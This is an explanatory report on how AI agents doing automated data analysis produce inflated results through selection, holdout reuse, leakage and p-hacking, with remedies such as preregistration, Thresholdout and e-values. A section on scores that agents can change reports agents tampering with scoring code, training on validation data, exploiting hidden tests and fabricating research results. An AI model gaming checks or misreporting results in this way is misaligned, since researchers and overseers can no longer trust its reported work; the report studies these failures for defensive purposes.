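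The inflation is easiest to calculate when all candidates are equally good, because the agent then picks the one with the largest error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed. A single error has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 2.5 standard errors. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one exceeds this threshold is 1 − 0.9938^100, or about 46%, and the expected value of the largest error is also about 2.5 standard errors.

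When the true correlation is zero, the standard error is about 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of people. With 300 people that is 0.058, so the best of 100 worthless models should have a correlation of about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.145. If that model had been the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.01.

| Equally good, independent candidates | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Expected best correlation if all true values are zero (300 people) |
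|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.19 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so the search does find better models. Suppose the true correlations of 100 models vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score about 0.38 and have a true correlation of about 0.29. The agent has found a model well above average, but the score overstates its true correlation.

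Candidates are rarely independent either, which reduces the inflation. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) measured this on random data that contained nothing to predict. When the search only varied the settings of one model, 100 trials behaved like about 3.5 independent ones. The best of three or four independent candidates should score only 0.8 to 1.0 standard errors too high. A search through 100 unrelated predictors, however, counts as 100 independent trials. The number of attempts in an agent's log is therefore a poor measure of the inflation unless the reader also knows how different the attempts were.

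### Using the same held-out data repeatedly

Held-out data give a fair score only if they were not used to choose the model. If the agent tests a model on the 300 people, revises it based on the score and tests it again, those people's data have influenced the revision. After enough rounds, the data are in effect training data, even if the agent has never seen any of the answers.

As an extreme example, suppose half of the 300 people sleep well and half badly, and the agent submits 100 lists of random guesses about which people are which. Each list gets about 50% right, some slightly more and some slightly less. The agent keeps the lists that scored above 50% and combines them by taking the majority guess for each person. The combined list will get about 63% right, although its only information about sleep leaked through the scores.

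*cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents operate computers, used a coding agent to find a method for estimating a new model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. The method had to choose the 32 tasks and predict the total. The agent had results from six models. Each candidate method was fitted to five models and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six, and the agent saw only the resulting error. Over 34 candidates, this error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points. One model is a small test, but the error the agent saw had clearly become useless as an estimate of the real error.

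Repeated use of a validation set often does much less damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude Opus agents build models for eight machine-learning datasets, including census records, images and text. The agents could submit models to be scored on a validation set but couldn't open it, and a separate holdout set stayed hidden. Even over several hundred attempts, the scores on the two sets stayed close. The agents did just as well when the harness told them only whether a model had beaten the best one so far.

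Part of the explanation is mathematical. An agent that gets only yes-or-no answers can receive only a limited number of different sequences of answers, M, and each sequence leads it to one model. With n validation examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the validation accuracy and the true accuracy of every one of these models is at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

M is inside a logarithm, so even a huge number of possible sequences widens the limit only moderately. Bertran, Roth and Wu give an example with 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, although about 14 million sequences could have led to the seventh. With 300 examples, the same formula gives limits of 10 and 19 points, which would be too wide to be of much use to the sleep researcher.

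The other part is that the successful strategies were simple. A second agent summarised each strategy in 32 tokens, roughly a line of text, and in 38 of 41 cases a third agent with no access to the validation data could match the original result to within 5% from that summary. Strategies this short consist mostly of familiar choices and can contain little information about quirks of the validation set. In *cua-speedrun*, by contrast, the agent could choose among about 10^27 sets of 32 tasks and had only six models to test them on. Both differences probably mattered, though neither study varied them separately.

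Evidence from human researchers is also mixed. Recht and others (2019), cited by Bertran, Roth and Wu, built new test sets for two widely used image collections. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Roelofs and others (2019) found little serious overfitting in more than a hundred public data-science competitions. However, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that choosing models by a noisy score can cause errors as large as the differences between the methods being compared.

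The agents behaved very differently when they could open the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 recorded models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu deliberately made overfitting easy, in some tasks by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels, so this result does not show how often agents would overfit in ordinary work.

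A fresh agent given a 128-token summary and the training data reproduced none of the 38 inflated scores, but it reproduced 58 of the other 64. A researcher could use the same test to check an agent's surprising result. Restricting feedback to yes or no can prevent inflated scores in the first place, as can Thresholdout, which adds noise to the feedback.

### A search through 116 brain-connectivity pipelines

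Chen and colleagues report a search in which both noise and the choice of score matter. They used brain scans and behavioural measures from healthy adults in the Human Connectome Project to study how well functional connectivity predicts cognitive performance. Functional connectivity is the degree to which activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. An agent in their harness, Brain Researcher, started from a published study and searched for a better prediction pipeline, which includes every step from the connectivity measure to the fitted model.

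The search used 326 people and cross-validation, which divides people into groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. The agent first tried 20 pipelines, the best of which reached a correlation of r = .373. It then made 96 more attempts, adapting its proposals to the results so far. Twelve of these failed for technical reasons, so 104 of the 116 pipelines got a score. The best reached r = .487.

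The researcher then froze a related pipeline that used the same kind of connectivity measure and compared it with a local reconstruction of the published method. The comparison used data from 244 people and nested cross-validation, which chooses the model's settings by further splitting only the training folds. The frozen pipeline scored higher in all ten repeats with different folds, with a median r of .332, compared with .235 for the reconstruction.

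The fall from .487 to .332 is not a clean measure of the inflation caused by the search, because too many other things changed at once. The frozen pipeline was related to the top scorer but not identical to it, and the comparison used fewer people and a different way of calculating the score. The calculation alone can change a score. In *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum* (2026), another study with Human Connectome Project data, one model scored 0.559 when the predictions from all folds were pooled and 0.550 when the score was averaged over folds.

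Even the .332 may be too high, because the 244 people came from the cohort the agent had used in its search. Nested cross-validation cannot correct for this, because the pipeline had already been chosen using that cohort's results. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the cognition scores for other variables before dividing people into folds, which could have leaked a little information from the test folds into the training folds.

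With 326 people and a true correlation of about .33, the standard error is about .05. By the formula for the best of many, if the 104 pipelines had been independent and equally good, the best would have scored about .12 too high by luck. The pipelines were variants tested on the same people, so the inflation was probably smaller. Luck could therefore account for much of the fall of .155, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

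The agent's lead of .098 over the reference has a 95% interval of .011 to .177 and is probably too high. The agent had searched for a pipeline that did well on this cohort, while the reference had no such advantage. The interval does not account for that search. The ten wins are weaker evidence than they appear, because all ten repeats used the same 244 people.

A later test used 81 held-out people, but it tested yet another pipeline and had no reference for comparison. The correlation was .232, and with so few people its 95% interval runs from about .01 to .43. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only a stable advantage within this cohort and say that no external dataset has confirmed the model.

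### Good correlations and bad predictions

A correlation shows whether people with higher predictions tend to have higher true values, but not whether the predictions are close to those values. Suppose three people sleep 6, 7 and 8 hours, and a model predicts 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is perfect (r = 1), but every prediction is two hours too high. Guessing the average of 7 hours for everyone would have been off by at most one hour.

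R² measures this difference. It is 1 minus the sum of the model's squared errors divided by the sum of squared errors from guessing the mean. Here the model's squared errors sum to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, and those from guessing the mean sum to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and any model with a negative R² is worse than guessing the mean.

In the connectivity search, the best of the first 20 pipelines had an r of .373 but an R² of −.036. Chen and colleagues later refitted the frozen pipeline to four other outcomes without changing its settings. The table gives medians over the ten repeats.

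| Outcome | r, frozen pipeline | r, reference | R², frozen pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | .332 | .235 | .107 |
| Tobacco use | .242 | .126 | .057 |
| Illicit drug use | .122 | .008 | −.003 |
| Personality and emotion | .075 | .006 | −.019 |
| Mental health | .001 | −.062 | −.047 |

The frozen pipeline had a higher correlation than the reference in 47 of 50 comparisons, but for three of the five outcomes it predicted worse than guessing the mean. For mental health, its correlation was practically zero, but still higher than the reference's in eight of ten comparisons because the reference was even worse. None of the pipeline's advantages on the four additional outcomes remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

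The right score depends on the question. A researcher can use the correlation to test whether connectivity contains any information about cognition, but predicting a particular patient's score also requires a good R². An agent told only to beat the reference could succeed without answering either question, much like the earlier agent that ignored the direction of an effect.

### One search system, two scores

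Searching for programs that score higher can produce excellent scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model rewrites a program to raise its score, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. ERA can also use and combine ideas from published papers.

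One of ERA's tasks came from genetics. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but their equipment and procedures leave traces in the data, which researchers have to remove without erasing real biological differences. A public benchmark compares methods for doing this with 13 measures on six datasets. Aygün and colleagues let ERA optimise its programs on a different dataset, chose the best version of each program on that same dataset, and only then scored the results on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells.

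Of 87 methods that ERA produced, 40 scored higher than every published method on the benchmark, and the best was 14% ahead of the best published one. Part of its success came from combining two existing methods. The 14% lead may be slightly inflated because it is the best of 87 results, but luck with one benchmark probably doesn't explain why 40 methods beat every published one. The test on fresh data does not show that the 13 measures capture everything a biologist cares about. ERA had the code for these measures during its search, so if they reward something irrelevant, its programs may have been optimised to produce it on any dataset.

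In another task, the score had a serious fault. ERA had to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. It was compared with an ensemble that combined forecasts from many expert teams, coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The score penalises forecasts that are wrong or give misleading ranges, so lower is better. Over the 2024/25 season, ERA averaged 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

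The teams had made their forecasts during the season, whereas Aygün and colleagues ran ERA afterwards with data available on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so ERA had better numbers for the weeks before each forecast than the teams had. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the most recent figure available when each forecast was made had since changed.

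| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the figures hardly changed. The nine cases with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, produced 20% of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of the improvement. The middle rows support this less clearly, since ERA did somewhat better even where the changes were small, but the pattern is hard to explain in another way.

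More forecasts of the same kind would only have made the misleading advantage look more certain. The score measured how well ERA forecasts with corrected data, but a health agency needs to know how well it forecasts with the data available on the day. The surest way to find out is to submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. According to Bracher and Funk, a revised version of ERA did this in the 2025/26 season and came first for all three diseases it forecast. The revised system combined several models instead of selecting one, so its success does not confirm the earlier figure of 11%. It is still much better evidence that such searches can produce useful forecasts.

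### Scores that the agent can change or bypass

ERA's advantage came from a mistake in the experimenters' set-up. An agent can also give itself an advantage if it can access the scoring code or the correct answers, as Queen and colleagues' system did when it reached its test data during development.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested how often agents cheat when they have to build machine-learning models and report a test score. The harness logged which files the agents opened and changed, and calculated a trusted score for comparison. In about half of the runs where nobody had told the agent to cheat, it tried to tamper with how the score was calculated or reported. When the harness locked the scoring code, this stopped completely, but the runs took about 25 to 31% longer. The experiment covered only three tasks and two language models, so the rate may be quite different for others.

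Locking the scoring code does not stop an agent from training on the test data. The researchers also ran scripted attacks of both kinds. Each defence alone blocked only one kind, while the two defences together blocked both.

Sometimes the feedback an agent receives includes the answers it is tested on. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved software for processing recordings of Quran recitation, and after each attempt they received a report listing failures alongside the expected answers. The researchers realised that a rising score could come from either a better algorithm or memorised answers. For the second experiment, they removed the answers from the report, set aside 107 cases, and used those cases to score the final programs themselves.

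A rising score may also reflect several faults at once. The agents discussed in *AIRA_2* (2026) compete on MLE-bench, a collection of data-science competitions, and choose their final entry by a validation score. Toledo and others (2025) found that choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of medal-winning entries by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the validation data, and notes that bugs can also inflate a score. A better validation score would probably achieve a smaller gain, because an entry chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test.

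Evaluators who measure an agent's abilities have the same problem. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and counted as cheating any attempt to raise the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model sometimes used its intermediate submissions to obtain information about hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

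METR wanted to estimate the length of task that the model can complete in half of its attempts, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
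| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes most of the evidence about several long tasks. METR also says that the wording of the task and other instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

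These were programming tasks, so the rate of cheating may not carry over to data analysis. But in its documentation for GPT-5.6, as quoted by the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A researcher who asks such a model to raise a score should keep the scoring code and test data where the model cannot access them, and calculate the final score herself.

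## Fixing plans and tests before results are seen

Even when a researcher withholds the test data, an agent can try different analyses on the data it has until one gives a favourable result. The usual defence is preregistration. Before seeing any results, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, exclusions, outcome and statistical test, and files this plan with a registry that records the date.

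In the supplement study, the plan might name hours slept as the outcome, count only daily users, exclude shift workers and allow a single test. If the agent gets p = 0.38 on that test and instead reports a result for women over 50, anyone who compares the report with the plan can see the switch. The plan should also state which results would count as support. Most of Claude Code's plans did not do this when Alizadeh and colleagues asked for supporting results.

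In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call preregistration safe but say that it can burden researchers and limit what they analyse. For example, a plan for the sleep survey might not cover the zero hours that the wrist tracker records when nobody wears it. The researcher would then have to depart from the plan and explain why.

### What a registered plan leaves open

Following a plan exactly does not make it a good plan. The asthma study that counted patients as treated only after two days of antibiotics would have been just as misleading if that definition had been registered in advance.

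A researcher can also file many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes two countermeasures. The registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the platform OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

With an agent, the date of the plan is also weak evidence that the analysis wasn't chosen for its result. Preregistration protects against selection, as Thomas and colleagues stress, because the data do not exist yet when the researcher commits, so she cannot have tried the analysis first. But people mostly give agents existing datasets, and Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 specifications in about 15 minutes. A researcher could have an agent do that, register the best specification within the hour and then have a fresh agent carry out the plan. The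 date would be genuine and the second agent's log would show one planned analysis, but the p-value would be as misleading as if there had been no plan. The date is good evidence only if there is independent evidence that the data were unavailable until then, for instance because their owner released them after the registration.

Even fixing the plan before the agent opens the data may not be enough if the model encountered the dataset, or papers about it, during training. An agent asked to plan another NHANES study of vitamin D and depression could use what it learned in training to choose a specification likely to produce the desired result. It could do this without opening a file, and its log would show nothing suspicious. Zhang and Li's Claude agents answered most of the study's biology questions correctly without any data. Using data collected after the model's training would avoid this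 problem.

### When a language model labels the data

Some researchers also use a language model as a measuring instrument. Suppose the sleep researcher collects written diaries instead of ratings, and a model labels each night as good or bad. The choice of model, prompt and settings then changes the data before anyone runs a statistical test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

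Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

If a researcher picked a reasonable model and prompt without looking at the results, her conclusion would be wrong about 31% of the time with the most capable models and half the time with the smallest. These errors were more often missed effects than false positives. If she picked the model and prompt by their results, she could reach almost any conclusion. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false positive. Where there was a true effect, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of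 cases, and at least one found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error, whereas the nature of the task explained 21%. No style of prompt was reliably safer. Manipulation was still easy because a handful of prompts often included one that produced an error in the desired direction.

Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10% when they used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30 to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought the rate down to its intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

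The 94.4% figure is probably somewhat too high. Baumann and colleagues assumed there was no effect whenever the human labels gave p above 0.05, but an analysis of human labels can also miss a real effect. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance, but this has the same problem with dates, because anyone can try prompts on a released model before registering one.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

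Thomas and colleagues propose to solve this by committing to a future model:

1. The researcher develops her prompts and analysis on current models, with as many trial runs as she likes.
2. She registers the whole procedure, including the prompts, settings, statistical test, treatment of unusable answers, and a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. She waits until a company releases the first eligible model.
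4. She runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

A researcher cannot have tuned her prompt to a model that nobody could use. The rule for eligible models may set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, but an outsider must be able to tell whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise she could reject a model that gives an inconvenient result.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The true share should be 0%, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second day's calorie count should be lower about half the time.

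They combined 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations of prompts and settings. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

| Test | Hacks that failed on the next model | 95% interval |
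|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 17 of 23 (74%) | 54 to 88% |
| Food diaries | 32 of 44 (73%) | 58 to 84% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one. Even if researchers had strategically registered whichever configuration had worked best or most often so far, at least 60% of their choices would have failed. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

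To test whether the protocol also suppressed real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95% of pairs. An effect found with one model reappeared with the next about as often as with the same model on a new sample.

However, the threshold for a hack was very low. In the diary task it was 53%, and a hundred coin tosses will give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 hacks in that task reached 59%, the rate that would be statistically significant with 100 pairs. Of all 184 usable results in the task, 24% reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those that followed a hack, so a hack on one model hardly made a hack on the next more likely. The protocol depends on this, but it also suggests that many of the hacks were chance fluctuations, which are easy to stop. In the review task, some prompts seemed to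 work across models, since 12% of all results reached the threshold, compared with 26% after a hack. Thomas and colleagues chose low thresholds to detect small shifts, and found that higher ones generally gave similar results.

A more basic limit is that the protocol can stop a search through prompts but not a search through the data, because the new model labels the old texts. If an agent has searched the diaries for a subgroup in which the second day happened to be lower, labels from every accurate model will show the same pattern. In the original supplement survey, where no model labels anything, the next model would run the same regression and get the same estimate.

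### A held-out set that can be used more than once

Held-out data can reveal when a result came from searching through the data, but they become less reliable with repeated use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that allows held-out data to be reused more times before they become unreliable. The analyst can change her plans freely as long as she follows fixed rules for consulting the held-out data.

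The algorithm works for any score that is an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of people whom a model correctly classifies as good or bad sleepers. The researcher sets a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. Each time the agent submits a model, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which itself varies slightly at random, it returns the training score. The agent learns only that the scores roughly agree.
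3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit off the budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the budget is 5. A simple model classifies 62% of the training group and 60% of the held-out group correctly, so the agent receives 62%. A more elaborate model scores 75% on the training group and 60% on the held-out group, so the agent receives the held-out score with some noise added, perhaps 61%, and the budget falls to 4.

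The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing facts about a group while revealing very little about any one member. If changing one person's record in the held-out set would hardly affect the answers the agent receives, the agent cannot learn enough about the individuals in that set to tailor a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The ordinary held-out set gave an accuracy of over 63%, because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the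 true accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of times it can catch a misleading training score grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as a limitation. The constants in the theorem are also very large. To guarantee with 95% probability that 100 answers are all within 0.1 of the truth, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out people, even with a budget of one misleading score. It requires so many because it has to cover the worst case, and the simulation worked with far fewer. Thresholdout may still help the sleep researcher, but the theorem gives no guarantee with only 300 people.

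### Adding up the evidence from several tests

Sometimes an agent has to run several different tests, and the result of one suggests the next. Choosing tests this way invalidates many standard methods for combining p-values. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, the system that Fa and Culjak cite as a model for falsification. POPPER fixes in advance how to combine the evidence and when to stop, but not which tests to run.

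In POPPER, one agent takes a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and proposes a consequence that the data could contradict, for example that the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes. It also states the null hypothesis, here that there is no such correlation. A language model scores each test's relevance, and POPPER discards tests that score too low. A second agent then writes and runs the code and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value.

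An e-value is a number, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence against it. One valid conversion, which matches the figures in Huang and colleagues' example, is

e = 1 / (2√p)

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this formula has an average value of exactly 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values, as if a gambler staked all her winnings on each new bet.

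| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28 |

For a 5% error rate, the product has to reach 1/0.05 = 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the product's expected value above 1. This limit holds even if the agent checks the product after every test and stops once the product reaches 20. In the table, the agent would have to continue after two tests and could reject the null hypothesis after three.

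Being able to stop at any time makes each test weaker. A single test would need p = 0.000625 to reach 20, and a test with p = 1 halves the product. In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave p = 1, the second gave 0.0088, the third failed to produce a p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047. Huang and colleagues report a final product of 30.78, which is roughly what the formula gives if the third test also counts as p = 1.

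### When the multiplication is valid

Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. If the null hypothesis is true, the next p-value must have at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05, whatever the earlier results were. P-values from new data on different people normally meet this condition.

Reusing data can push the error rate above 5%. If the supplement users in the sample happen to be good sleepers, tests of three different sleep measures may all give low p-values, and multiplying the three e-values counts the same luck three times. In the extreme case, an agent could repeat one test ten times on the same data. A weak result of p = 0.10 has an e-value of 1.58, but multiplying ten copies gives about 98. The product would reach 20 whenever p was below about 0.137, so the error rate would be nearly 14%. Looking at the data before choosing a test can raise the error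 rate even more, because the agent can pick a test it already expects to succeed.

Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the agent that designs the tests see only descriptions of the tables and the earlier results. But their published prompt mentions example rows, which would reveal a little of the data. Their proof also assumes that the model's training was independent of the data, which is doubtful for public databases that many papers have described.

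The proof also requires every test to be relevant to the main hypothesis, so that if the hypothesis is false, the test has no effect to find. In one failure, POPPER set out to test whether the gene RAB39A affects interleukin-2 but examined only the gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It wrongly accepted the hypothesis because of a highly significant result that was unrelated to interleukin-2.

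### How well POPPER worked

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on data whose columns they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. To measure power, the share of true hypotheses that the system accepts, they used published findings from several fields (DiscoveryBench) and genes that laboratory screens had linked to two immune proteins. They ran POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allowed three to five tests per hypothesis. They aimed for an error rate of 10%, so the product of the tests' e-values had to reach only 10 for POPPER to accept a hypothesis.

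| Benchmark | Error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 64% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59% |

POPPER slightly exceeded the intended rate on DiscoveryBench, although Huang and colleagues write that it stayed below that rate on all datasets. The excess was well within the variation between runs. Shuffling the data also makes the test favourable to POPPER, because a model's knowledge of published results is then of little use.

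Error rates were higher without the safeguards. They rose to between 17 and 31% when Huang and colleagues combined the p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests. Without the relevance check, the rate for interleukin-2 was 34%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 78%, because multiplying e-values correctly doesn't help if the agent's p-values are wrong. Misinterpreted p-values were also the most common problem in the 128 failed runs that the researchers examined, at 36%.

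They also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks. POPPER had similar error rates and power, was 9.7 times as fast, and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. But each person did only two tasks, and each rate was based on only nine tasks, so the study is more convincing about speed than about accuracy, where it could have missed a large difference.

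POPPER's tests are designed to refute the null hypothesis, which is less demanding than trying to refute the researcher's own explanation. E-values limit errors due to chance but not those due to bias. If supplement users sleep better because they drink less coffee, test after test may reject "no difference", and the product of their e-values will grow no matter how carefully the agent calculates it.

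Even with an error rate of 10%, most of the hypotheses POPPER accepts can be false if few of those it tests are true. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of which are true. With a power of 60% and an error rate of 10%, POPPER would accept 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so about three quarters of the accepted hypotheses would be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a stricter threshold when there are many hypotheses. To keep the chance of one or more false discoveries among 1,000 hypotheses at 10%, each product would have to reach 10,000 instead of 10.

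## Measuring how a result depends on the choice of analysis

A registered plan commits the sleep researcher to one specification. Another careful researcher might have registered a different one and got a different answer, and neither would learn this from her own result. They could find out with a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable specification and reports how much the results vary.

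### Running every reasonable version

Four researchers, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, proposed the method in 2016 and tried it on another group's study. It had reported that women's religious and political attitudes shift over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. To test this, the group had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to predict a woman's next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Each decision had between two and five reasonable options, many of which the group had used in other papers. Combining them gave 120 versions of the data from the study's first survey and 210 versions from its second.

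The group had published p = 0.012 for religiosity in the first survey, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a p-value below 0.05, compared with 88 of 210 in the second survey. For social attitudes, the result depended heavily on one badly worded question, which put women who were dating and women involved with only one partner in the same box. Almost every version was significant if the analyst counted these women as single, and almost none was if she counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question could resolve this ambiguity, which more computing can't do.

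Gelman has since warned against taking multiverse analysis too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss using it to criticise a study, persuade readers and draw conclusions, and they have the most doubts about the last use. They note that some multiverses now contain billions of models.

### Seventy teams, one set of brain scans

A multiverse analysis includes only the choices its author thinks of. To learn what choices researchers make in practice, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave the same functional MRI data to 70 independent teams (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 2020). Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scans need a lot of processing before anyone can run a statistical test, and no two teams processed them in the same way.

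The data came from 108 people making risky decisions. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the decision. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, gives figures showing that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% on some questions to 84% on another. On five of the nine questions, roughly a fifth to two fifths of teams said yes, so someone who read only one team's paper could easily have seen the minority answer.

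Nobody knew the true answers, so we can't tell from the study which teams were right. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that researchers need to run and report several analyses of the same data. Teams don't always disagree this much. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project that used fNIRS, a technique that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of the groups in that project agreed on five of the seven hypotheses.

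### Building and reading a specification curve

Several hundred results are hard to read as a list. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a way to display and test them. The researcher first lists the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. She then runs them all, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, and tests whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

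Suppose the sleep researcher has three decisions, each with two options. She can define a user as anyone who took a pill last month or only someone who takes one daily, she can keep or exclude shift workers, and she can adjust for coffee or not. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The table lists their invented results, sorted by estimate.

| Extra sleep (minutes) | 95% interval | Supplement users | Shift workers | Adjusted for coffee |
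|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 to 8 | Any | Kept | Yes |
| 1 | −9 to 11 | Any | Excluded | Yes |
| 2 | −9 to 13 | Daily | Kept | Yes |
| 4 | −8 to 16 | Daily | Excluded | Yes |
| 7 | −2 to 16 | Any | Kept | No |
| 9 | −1 to 19 | Any | Excluded | No |
| 10 | −1 to 21 | Daily | Kept | No |
| 13 | 1 to 25 | Daily | Excluded | No |

In a plot, the estimates form a rising curve, and marks under each point show the analysis choices that produced it. Seven of the eight estimates are positive, but only the last is significant, so reporting only that one would mislead readers.

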